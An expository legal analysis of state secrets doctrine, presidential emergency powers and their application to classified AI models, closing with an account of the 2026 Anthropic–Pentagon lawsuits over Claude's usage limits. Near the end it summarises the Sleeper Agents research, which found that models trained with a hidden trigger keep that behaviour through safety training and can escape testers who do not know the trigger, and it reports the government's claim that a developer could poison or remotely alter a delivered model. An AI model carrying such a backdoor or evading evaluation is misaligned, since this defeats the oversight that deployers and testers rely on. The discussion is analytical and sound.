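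Two Supreme Court decisions in March 2022 strengthened the government's position. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA prison. The European Court of Human Rights had found in 2014 that the CIA had held him in Poland, and newspapers had reported it for years, but the American government had never confirmed it. Breyer, who had dissented in *Clapper*, wrote the main opinion, in which the Court accepted that official confirmation could do harm even when the public already knows the facts.

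The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law explains that the majority kept the burden of proof on the government but relaxed it, because a full showing of the harm might itself reveal the secret. In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted a judge to read the evidence privately first. Murphy (2025) argues in *The Chamber of Secrets* that the Court effectively announced that judges will no longer review the executive's claims in certain situations. This goes a little too far, since the justices did examine the CIA director's reasons for refusing to confirm the prison's location. But the ruling considerably reduces the value of press reports as evidence. A plaintiff with a dozen newspaper articles about a classified model might still be unable to make an official confirm or deny them.

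*FBI v. Fazaga*, decided the next day, began with an FBI informant who made recordings in California mosques. American surveillance law lets judges read secret surveillance records in private to decide whether the surveillance was legal. A lower court had ruled that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege in such cases. All nine justices disagreed, but they did not decide whether the privilege required dismissing the suit. Goitein, in *The State Secrets Sidestep*, says that courts still don't know when the privilege can end a whole case, or whether it comes from the Constitution or only from earlier court rulings. If it comes only from rulings, Congress could limit it with an ordinary statute.

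### The stealth aircraft that no court could judge

*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) shows what happens when both sides have a serious case and the deciding facts are secret. According to the opinion, available on FindLaw, the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas (later bought by Boeing) in 1988 to develop the A-12 Avenger, a carrier-based stealth aircraft, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years late and spending at least $120 million a month. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the Navy would switch to paying their costs, but in January 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract and declared them in default.

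By then the companies had spent $3.88 billion. The Navy had paid them $2.68 billion and wanted about $1.35 billion of it back. The companies sued, arguing that the government had caused their failure. The Air Force already had two stealth aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117A, and the companies said it should have shared what it knew about building them. Lower courts had recognised a duty to share information where the government has "superior knowledge" that a contractor needs and cannot easily find.

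To prove this, the companies had to find out what the Air Force knew. Officials gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to the two secret programmes, and let four of them see even the most sensitive parts. But in March 1993 a former Navy official, testifying under oath, revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to hear. Copies of his testimony circulated for a month, and public court papers quoted it, before security officials noticed. In July another witness revealed more. The acting secretary of the Air Force warned that even harmless-looking questions might expose covert programmes, and the trial court stopped all inquiry into the government's superior knowledge.

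Each side had enough evidence to make a persuasive case on that point, but the trial court thought any ruling without the hidden facts would be a "sham". In 1996, for other reasons, it awarded the companies $1.2 billion, the difference between what they had spent and what the Navy had paid. An appeals court reversed the award. After further trials and appeals, the lower courts decided that the companies had defaulted and that the question of superior knowledge still could not be litigated. So the government could press its own claim while its secrecy blocked the companies' main defence.

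All nine justices found this unfair. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a court that cannot hear the defence should not enforce the claim either, and must leave the parties where they stood the day they filed suit. The companies therefore did not have to return the $1.35 billion, and they could not recover the $1.2 billion. Scalia called the result "rough, very rough, equity". The Court sent back the question of whether the government had any duty to share its knowledge. In 2014, before anyone had decided whose fault the failure was, the companies settled by giving the Navy aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million.

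A dispute over a classified model could easily end the same way. If an agency refused to pay for a model that made too many mistakes, the developer might reply that the agency had withheld the data needed to fix them. If a judge couldn't examine the data, whichever side held the money would keep it. Scalia suggested that contractors could protect themselves by negotiating the timing and size of their payments. The public has no such protection, although it learned from the A-12 case what the aircraft had cost and how late it was.

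### Why judges defer, and what the accident report contained

Cassman (2015), in *Keep it secret, keep it safe*, compiled more than 300 state secrets cases. He found that the government had invoked the state secrets privilege much more often since the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that courts had become less likely to rule on it. The rate at which courts uphold the privilege would therefore understate how often secrecy defeats plaintiffs, because a judge who dismisses a case for lack of standing never rules on the privilege. Cassman also found that criminal defendants had particular difficulty overcoming it.

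Judges have good reasons to defer to the government. The head of an intelligence agency knows what an adversary has already discovered, while a judge who reads a single file usually does not. The mosaic argument, that harmless-looking facts can reveal a secret when combined, also has some force. Scalia gave an example from the A-12 case, in which the government kept claiming the privilege even after it had let the companies' lawyers into the B-2 and F-117A programmes, so an observer could infer that it was hiding other stealth aircraft. The 1993 testimony also shows that litigation can reveal secrets by accident. A judge can reconsider a refusal to disclose, but cannot undo a disclosure once a foreign government has learned the secret.

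Critics respond by pointing to the accident report that the Air Force withheld in *Reynolds*. Judy Palya Loether, whose father died in the crash, obtained a declassified copy in 2000. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it mentioned "secret electronic gear" on board without details, and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. The base commander, the mechanics and the crew had all made errors, and the secret project had nothing to do with the crash.

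The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, accusing the Air Force of lying to the justices (Los Angeles Times, 2004). The Court refused without comment in June 2003. The families then sued for fraud, and the government replied that papers which look trivial today may have been sensitive half a century ago. In *Herring v. US* (2005), three Third Circuit judges, including future Supreme Court Justice Alito, ruled that the families had not shown perjury. They accepted that the Air Force might honestly have meant to protect details of the B-29 itself, rather than the equipment it was testing.

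In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court built the modern state secrets privilege on an accident report that none of the justices had read and that would have helped the widows a great deal. This history does not prove that the Air Force lied. The trial judge could have read the report in his chambers without revealing any secret to the public. The argument that judges lack the competence to assess secret material was also weak in this case, since a judge can understand a report about careless maintenance. Some courts already read secret evidence routinely.

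### A traveller flagged by a secret model

Suppose border officers stop an American every time she returns from abroad, question her for hours and search her phone. She has no criminal record, and she suspects that a classified model that analyses intelligence reports has marked her as a risk. She sues the Department of Homeland Security and asks the court to bar it from using the model on her.

She can easily prove an injury, because the officers held her. Proving that the model caused it is harder. Her name might be on an ordinary watch list, or resemble a suspect's, or an officer might have been suspicious of her travels. She would have to show that the model exists, that it scored her, and that the officers acted on the score. If she asked for the records, the department could give a Glomar response. If she asked the judge to check privately, the government would cite Alito's footnote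 and say that a terrorist could use the same lawsuit to learn whether he was under suspicion.

A leak or an official announcement might help her, depending on what it revealed. If it showed that the model scored every returning passenger, she would be in much the same position as the ACLU with its Verizon account, and could at least challenge the scoring. If it showed only that the department had such a model and used it on selected people, she could still only guess whether it had been used on her.

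Even if she had standing, she would face the state secrets privilege. The secretary of homeland security would probably claim it over the model's data, its criteria and whether it had flagged her. A judge would probably accept the claim based on a written statement. The department could not rebut her accusation without discussing the model, so the judge might well dismiss the case, as courts did in the Wikimedia and Jeppesen cases.

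Her claim against the model would most likely fail earlier, for lack of standing, because she could not show what had caused the searches. She would do better to leave the model out and challenge how the officers treated her, though she might win that case without learning whether the model existed. The judge could then exclude any secret evidence and still decide whether the officers had held her too long or had needed a warrant to search her phone.

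One traveller did get an explanation, but it took nine years. In January 2005 airline staff in San Francisco found the name of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the government's No Fly List, and police handcuffed and detained her. So, unlike the traveller in the example, she knew which list had caused her trouble. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, but Judge William Alsup let the case go to trial, partly behind closed doors. In January 2014 he ruled that she had been listed by mistake, because an FBI agent had misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes.

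## Court limits on emergency powers

Plaintiffs challenging surveillance and secret prisons have mostly lost because the facts they needed were secret. But judges have sometimes stopped a president without examining secret facts, by ruling that no law gave him the power he claimed. A president could claim several emergency powers over AI companies, but Congress wrote most of them with factories, banks or radio stations in mind. No court seems to have decided how far they apply to training an AI model.

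### Ordering a company to supply or change a model

The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 for the Korean War, is the most direct of these powers. Its first title lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, require companies that can fill those orders to accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. He can do this whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence, without declaring an emergency. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison.

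The Pentagon requires companies to put its orders first hundreds of thousands of times a year. An AI company that received such an order would have to run the Pentagon's jobs before those of its other customers. The Defense Production Act's broader powers are largely untested. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined them after the Pentagon threatened to use the act against the company, a threat it had apparently dropped within days, according to Lawfare. He distinguishes a demand for the same model without the contract's limits on its use from an order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain tasks.

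If officials only wanted the limits removed, they could argue that the weights were unchanged and that they were buying an existing product on new terms. The company could answer that the limits are part of the product and that it offers no one an unrestricted version. Federal regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side would clearly win, but that the broad wording of the allocation power favours the government.

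A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to require companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make. Some agencies have read the act more broadly.

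The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, because he thought Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI was relying on a general statute about court orders, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would have a stronger case against an AI company. The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its decisions about what its model will not do as a form of speech, but the courts have not settled that question.

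An order to train a new model on classified data would raise the same dispute about new products. Even if the order stood, the president could not use the DPA to stop the company's engineers from resigning, because the act's priority power excludes employment contracts.

A president could not use the Defense Production Act to seize a model's weights. The original act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used another part of the act to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of weights. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that he had no statutory authority for some of the order's provisions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had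 ruled on that question.

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap law, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The president signed the stopgap in September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal. That renewal would newly limit the president's use of the first title to addressing a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

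### Foreign threats, networks and unsigned orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 requires a declared emergency. It lets the president block or restrict certain foreign-related transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026). The president could probably use it to forbid an American cloud company from renting computers to a Chinese AI developer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules under IEEPA that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained powerful models.

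IEEPA does not obviously let the president force an American company to train a model for the US government, because it covers dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The act also exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer that publishes its model's weights openly could similarly argue that the exemption covers them, although it does not cover some exports that other laws control.

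Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close or take over radio stations once he proclaims a national emergency, and wire communication facilities once he proclaims a state or threat of war. Government lawyers might argue that a data centre answering users over the internet is a wire communication facility. The company running it would reply that working out an answer is different from transmitting it. The government's argument would be weaker still for training, which need not send anything outside the building. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* accordingly lists the DPA and IEEPA among the most promising existing powers over frontier models, and section 706 among the less promising.

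Officials also keep draft orders, known as presidential emergency action documents, ready for a president to sign in a crisis. The Eisenhower administration wrote the first ones in case of nuclear attack. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, says that they are classified and that none has ever been declassified or leaked. The Fulcrum, a news site, reports that other records show early Cold War drafts claimed to authorise martial law and press censorship. The Brennan Center concluded from George W. Bush administration files that at least one draft was meant to implement section 706. But the George W. Bush Presidential Library withheld nearly all the contents. Its *Binder* (2022) includes sheets recording that archivists had removed a five-page draft executive order, and then another.

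Nobody outside government knows whether any of the current drafts mentions AI. Signing one would not give the president new power. He would still need authority from a statute or the Constitution, and a court could in principle ask him to identify that authority.

### The steel seizure

The leading case on that question began on 8 April 1952, when President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a national strike was due to start. American troops were fighting in Korea, and the defence secretary swore in an affidavit that a stoppage would endanger them. The companies went to court at once, and a federal judge in Washington ruled for them three weeks later. The Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court could decide it.

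On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the justices ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman's lawyers did not rely on a statute. Two laws let the government take property under certain conditions, and one of them was the DPA, which still contained its requisition power. But officials had not met the conditions, and the government called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes.

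The majority did not reject the defence secretary's warning, but held that even if he was right, Congress had to decide whether the government could take the mills. Truman gave them back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

The five justices who sided with Black each wrote a separate opinion, and later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them.

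A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's permission, because he can add its authority to his own. A Defense Production Act order requiring a company to run the Pentagon's AI jobs first would be in this category, and a court challenge to it would very probably fail.

If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on his own constitutional authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Suppose he ordered a developer to delay a model's release for 30 days while agencies tested it, and cited only his role as commander-in-chief. If no statute dealt with the matter, a court's ruling might depend on how urgent the danger seemed.

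A president has the least power when he defies Congress. He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away. He would be in this position if he told the National Security Agency to run a model on Americans' phone calls without the court orders that surveillance law requires. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category too.

Seizing a company's weights would be harder to classify under Jackson's grouping, which he admitted was somewhat oversimplified. The company would argue that Congress withdrew the power in 1953, and the government would argue that letting a power expire is not the same as forbidding it.

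The government won a dispute of this kind in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Iran, the president had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts. An engineering company with a claim of more than $3 million objected. The Supreme Court found that IEEPA let the president cancel court orders freezing Iranian property. No statute expressly let him suspend the claims themselves, but the Court allowed that too, partly because Congress had long accepted presidents settling such claims.

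Government lawyers could similarly argue that Congress had accepted military AI by funding it year after year. This argument would be less convincing for a secret programme, since members cannot accept something they have never heard of. The government might reply that it had briefed a few committee leaders in private.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs, which no earlier president had done. According to the American Society of International Law, the tariffs ranged from a general rate of 10% for all trading partners to 25% for Canadian and Mexican goods and 145% for some Chinese goods.

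On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Trump in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president "regulate" importation, and the question was whether that word covers tariffs. *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that six justices agreed that the text does not allow tariffs.

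Chief Justice John Roberts's second reason was the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to say so clearly if it has handed over a power of vast economic or political importance. The government said the doctrine should not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs. Roberts disagreed, and suggested that courts should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026).

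The major questions doctrine may help an AI company resist a broad reading of the DPA less than Rozenshtein suggests. King, Farah and Clark (2026) point out in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* that only three justices relied on it in the tariff case. The Court's three Democratic appointees rejected the tariffs on the statute's text alone, and the dissenters would have upheld them. The DPA is also plainly a law for directing companies, whereas IEEPA never mentions tariffs. A company ordered to retrain its model would probably do better to argue about the meaning of "services" than about major questions.

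The ruling came 384 days after the first tariff order and 107 days after the justices heard the case. Two lower courts had found many of the tariffs unlawful, in May and August 2025, but the government kept collecting them during its appeals and took in well over $100 billion. A court can order refunds, and the Truman administration could hand back the steel mills. If a company had to give the government a copy of its weights, a ruling a year later could not restore the company's control of the model, because officials might have made other copies or used what they had learned. The company would need a temporary court order within days, before it handed over the weights.

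### When judges accepted the government's reasons

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from military areas. The army used this power to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the west coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, stayed, and a court convicted him of violating the order. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in December 1944. Black, who would write the steel opinion eight years later, said the justices could not reject the military's judgement that some of these people were disloyal and that the army could not quickly identify them.

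The government had evidence against that judgement. John DeWitt, the general in charge, claimed in his official report that people on the coast had been signalling to enemy ships by radio and with lights. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated such stories and found nothing to support them. A naval intelligence officer had concluded that the government could deal with the few disloyal people individually. Two Justice Department lawyers tried to warn the Supreme Court about DeWitt's report in a footnote to the government's brief, but after the War Department objected, their superiors weakened the footnote so much that it no longer gave a clear warning.

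In the early 1980s the researchers Peter Irons and Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the records in government files. They also found that the War Department had changed DeWitt's original report, which said more time would not have helped the army separate the loyal from the disloyal. Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, threw out Korematsu's conviction in November 1983, nearly 40 years after the Supreme Court's ruling. In her written opinion of April 1984, she found substantial support for the claim that the government had deliberately left out relevant information and given the courts misleading information.

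In his 1944 dissent, Jackson objected that the Court had no real evidence of military necessity, only an unsworn statement by DeWitt that nobody had cross-examined. A judge asked to accept that an emergency requires a secret AI model would face the same difficulty, and the intelligence behind the claim might consist of the model's own output. Government lawyers who did not know how often the model was wrong could mislead the court unintentionally.

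The Supreme Court said in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) that *Korematsu* had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided". In the same opinion, it upheld President Trump's restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries by five votes to four. The immigration statute let him bar foreigners whenever he found that their entry would harm the country, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause". The challengers also argued, quoting Trump's campaign speeches, that the real motive was hostility to Muslims. Roberts asked only whether national security could reasonably explain the policy, and found that it could.

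The government relied on a worldwide review of how countries vet travellers, but did not publish the resulting report. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the report was only 17 pages long, and Roberts replied that its length was a poor measure of its substance. Although *Korematsu* was about citizens whom the army forced from their homes and *Hawaii* was about foreigners seeking to enter the country, the government won both cases without having to prove its reasons in open court.

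### What happens when the order is secret

The steel companies and the importers could read the orders they were challenging, and those orders had clearly cost them money. The steel companies could easily pay for lawyers. Learning Resources, an educational toy maker, and V.O.S. Selections, a wine importer, were much smaller, but advocacy groups and large law firms supported the wider challenge and a dozen states joined it. In both cases the judges could rule by reading the law, without deciding whether the emergency was real.

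These advantages do not guarantee a win. Dames & Moore had a public order, a large claim and a question of law, but still lost. Korematsu and the state of Hawaii also knew which orders they were fighting and had capable lawyers, but their cases depended more on whether the government's reasons were true. Four or five famous cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a challenger does best when the judge can decide the case without assessing the president's factual claims.

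The statutes differ in how easily a president could hide his use of them. A declaration of emergency under IEEPA must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and section 706 requires a proclamation. The president could still rely on an old declaration, since dozens remain in force. The DPA's first title requires neither a declaration nor a proclamation, and an order to a single company does not have to appear in the Federal Register, so a president could send a classified priority order without announcing it. When Trump used another part of the act to help weapons production in 2026, he released a memo, which CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported the same day. The House committee's bill would make secret priority orders harder to issue by requiring one of three public declarations first.

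The government already keeps some of its AI rules from the public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration had still not released its framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that Trump's June 2026 order on AI rests on broad discretion and is meant to bypass accountability to the courts.

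A company that receives a secret order knows about it and can show that the order affects it. It could ask a judge to hear the case under seal, but it may not want to. The steel owners sued partly because they feared that the government would raise wages at their expense, while an AI company might be happy with the price and keen to win the next contract. The DPA also protects a company from damages claims over anything it does to comply, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A customer whose work was delayed because the Pentagon's came first would therefore gain little by suing, and might never learn why the work was late.

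The DPA does not seem to forbid companies from revealing orders. But if officials classified an order, a company with a security clearance would have to keep it secret, and could not easily seek help from other companies, advocacy groups or the press. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, faced a similar restriction after the FBI demanded a customer's records in 2004 and forbade him to tell anyone. He sued as "John Doe" with the ACLU's help. He could not identify himself publicly until 2010, and the rest of the gag lasted until 2015.

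Secrecy interferes least with deciding whether a statute authorises an order. A judge doesn't need to know what a model is for to decide whether the DPA allows the government to force its retraining. But to decide whether the government wants an existing product or a new one, the judge has to know what the company already makes and what the order requires. If those details are secret, the government can ask the court to exclude them, and even a dispute about what the statute means can then fail for lack of facts.

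Courts may have no order to review if a company gives in to a private warning that the government could use the Defense Production Act against it. In November 2026 the *Washington Post*, citing three unnamed people, reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the law as leverage to get Jensen Huang back as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. One of the three said officials could have used it to push more of Nvidia's production into military work. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays the report and a Pentagon official's denial that any such conversations took place.

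## Anthropic's lawsuits over military use of its model

In 2026 two federal courts ruled on a dispute about Claude, a frontier model that the American military was running on classified networks. The dispute began over two sentences in a usage policy. The courts reached opposite results under different statutes.

### The two limits

Anthropic and the Pentagon got on well until autumn 2025. In July the Pentagon had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than the one for the public, and allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision.

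That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. An agency can lawfully buy a lot of commercial data about Americans, for example, and a model could assemble it into profiles of millions of people. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

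On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. By then newspapers were starting to report the disagreement, and Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

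At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced Amazon, which supplies the military and rents computers to Anthropic, to give up one of the two customers.

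Several agencies began removing Claude within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Why there were two cases

On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement laws. Both laws let him exclude a supplier whose products endanger sensitive government systems, but Congress defined the danger differently in each.

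| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage covered technology, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
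| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two to one, 25 September |

The second law is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under it can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The first law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in an ordinary trial court, along with the two social media posts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

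Judge Rita Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the posts and the first designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active war. The court agreed to hear the case quickly, but in the meantime the Pentagon could keep removing Claude under the second law, despite Anthropic's win under the first.

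### What Anthropic could reach after delivery

Michael set out the government's reasons for the first designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the first working day after the posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed its limits. He also wrote that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a black box under the control of "a hostile party".

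Anthropic replied with sworn statements from its chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business. The government offered no evidence against these statements on the main technical questions, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's account of them.

Once Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access the model, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change by itself during use. To change it, Anthropic would have to train a new version, and the Pentagon decides when to install one. Before installing it, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the new version with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and it cannot see the prompts that military users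 type.

The government's case changed as these facts came out. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his second sworn statement discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government's lawyers dropped the claim in the other case that Anthropic could control Claude after delivery. They also conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Opacity therefore could not explain why the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic, since the models replacing Claude are just as opaque.

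The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. Lin dismissed this because the department tests each version and had not claimed that its tests would miss the poisoning. The government may have had a better argument than its lawyers made. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports that a team led by Anthropic researchers trained models to behave well until they saw a trigger, and that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Testers who do not know the trigger could easily miss it. But this is true of any developer's models, and the department had no evidence that Anthropic planned to poison its own.

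These technical findings rest on limited evidence. Lin accepted them because nobody disputed them. No independent expert examined the military's installation, and the statements came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain. But the government controls the networks and was well placed to contradict Anthropic about remote access, so its silence is substantial evidence for the company's account on that point.

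### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

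Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the memorandum, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. Lin also pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department cleared the company for top-secret work and praised its model. She found no mention of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public.

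The government argued that Anthropic's refusal to sign would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. Lin thought the government's own filings undermined this. Its lawyers had written that, whatever rights the contract gave the department, it feared secret changes to the model, which implied that signing would not have changed the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later held talks with the company about using its newer Mythos model. At the hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

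Her argument that the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation is weaker. She thought the threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. But an official could sensibly believe both that the military needed Claude and that the company's power to set conditions on it was dangerous, and those beliefs together would even be a reason to threaten compulsion.

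On due process, Lin held that the government must normally warn an American company before labelling it a security risk and barring it from federal work. It must show the company the unclassified evidence and let it answer. Anthropic saw the memorandum only after it had sued. With earlier notice, it could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access. The government could hardly claim that secrecy had prevented a warning, because it later filed its entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

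She also found that the designation violated section 3252. In her view, Congress meant the statute for covert attacks, and a supplier that argues openly about contract terms is not an adversary threatening sabotage. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he had only asserted that none were available. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

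Anthropic lost one claim, which relied on the steel seizure case to argue that Trump lacked any authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that a few passing references to procurement statutes did not prove this. She therefore decided the case on the officials' motives and procedures, without limiting the president's power to choose suppliers.

### What "manipulate" means

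The D.C. Circuit heard the other case on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. The department reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026). On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the government.

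Anthropic had argued that section 4713 required bad intent, because the words before "otherwise manipulate" are about sabotage and malice. Katsas went through the definition word by word and concluded that the statute covered what Anthropic did to the model, whatever its reasons. He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as calling such manipulation a "certainty", while accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions".

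It was therefore enough for the majority that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions, and that Claude had refused some government requests, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note. The majority did not need to believe that the company could access a military network. Katsas also explained how his ruling could be consistent with Lin's. The statute in Lin's case covers only an adversary, a word that suggests hostility, while the statute in his covers "any person".

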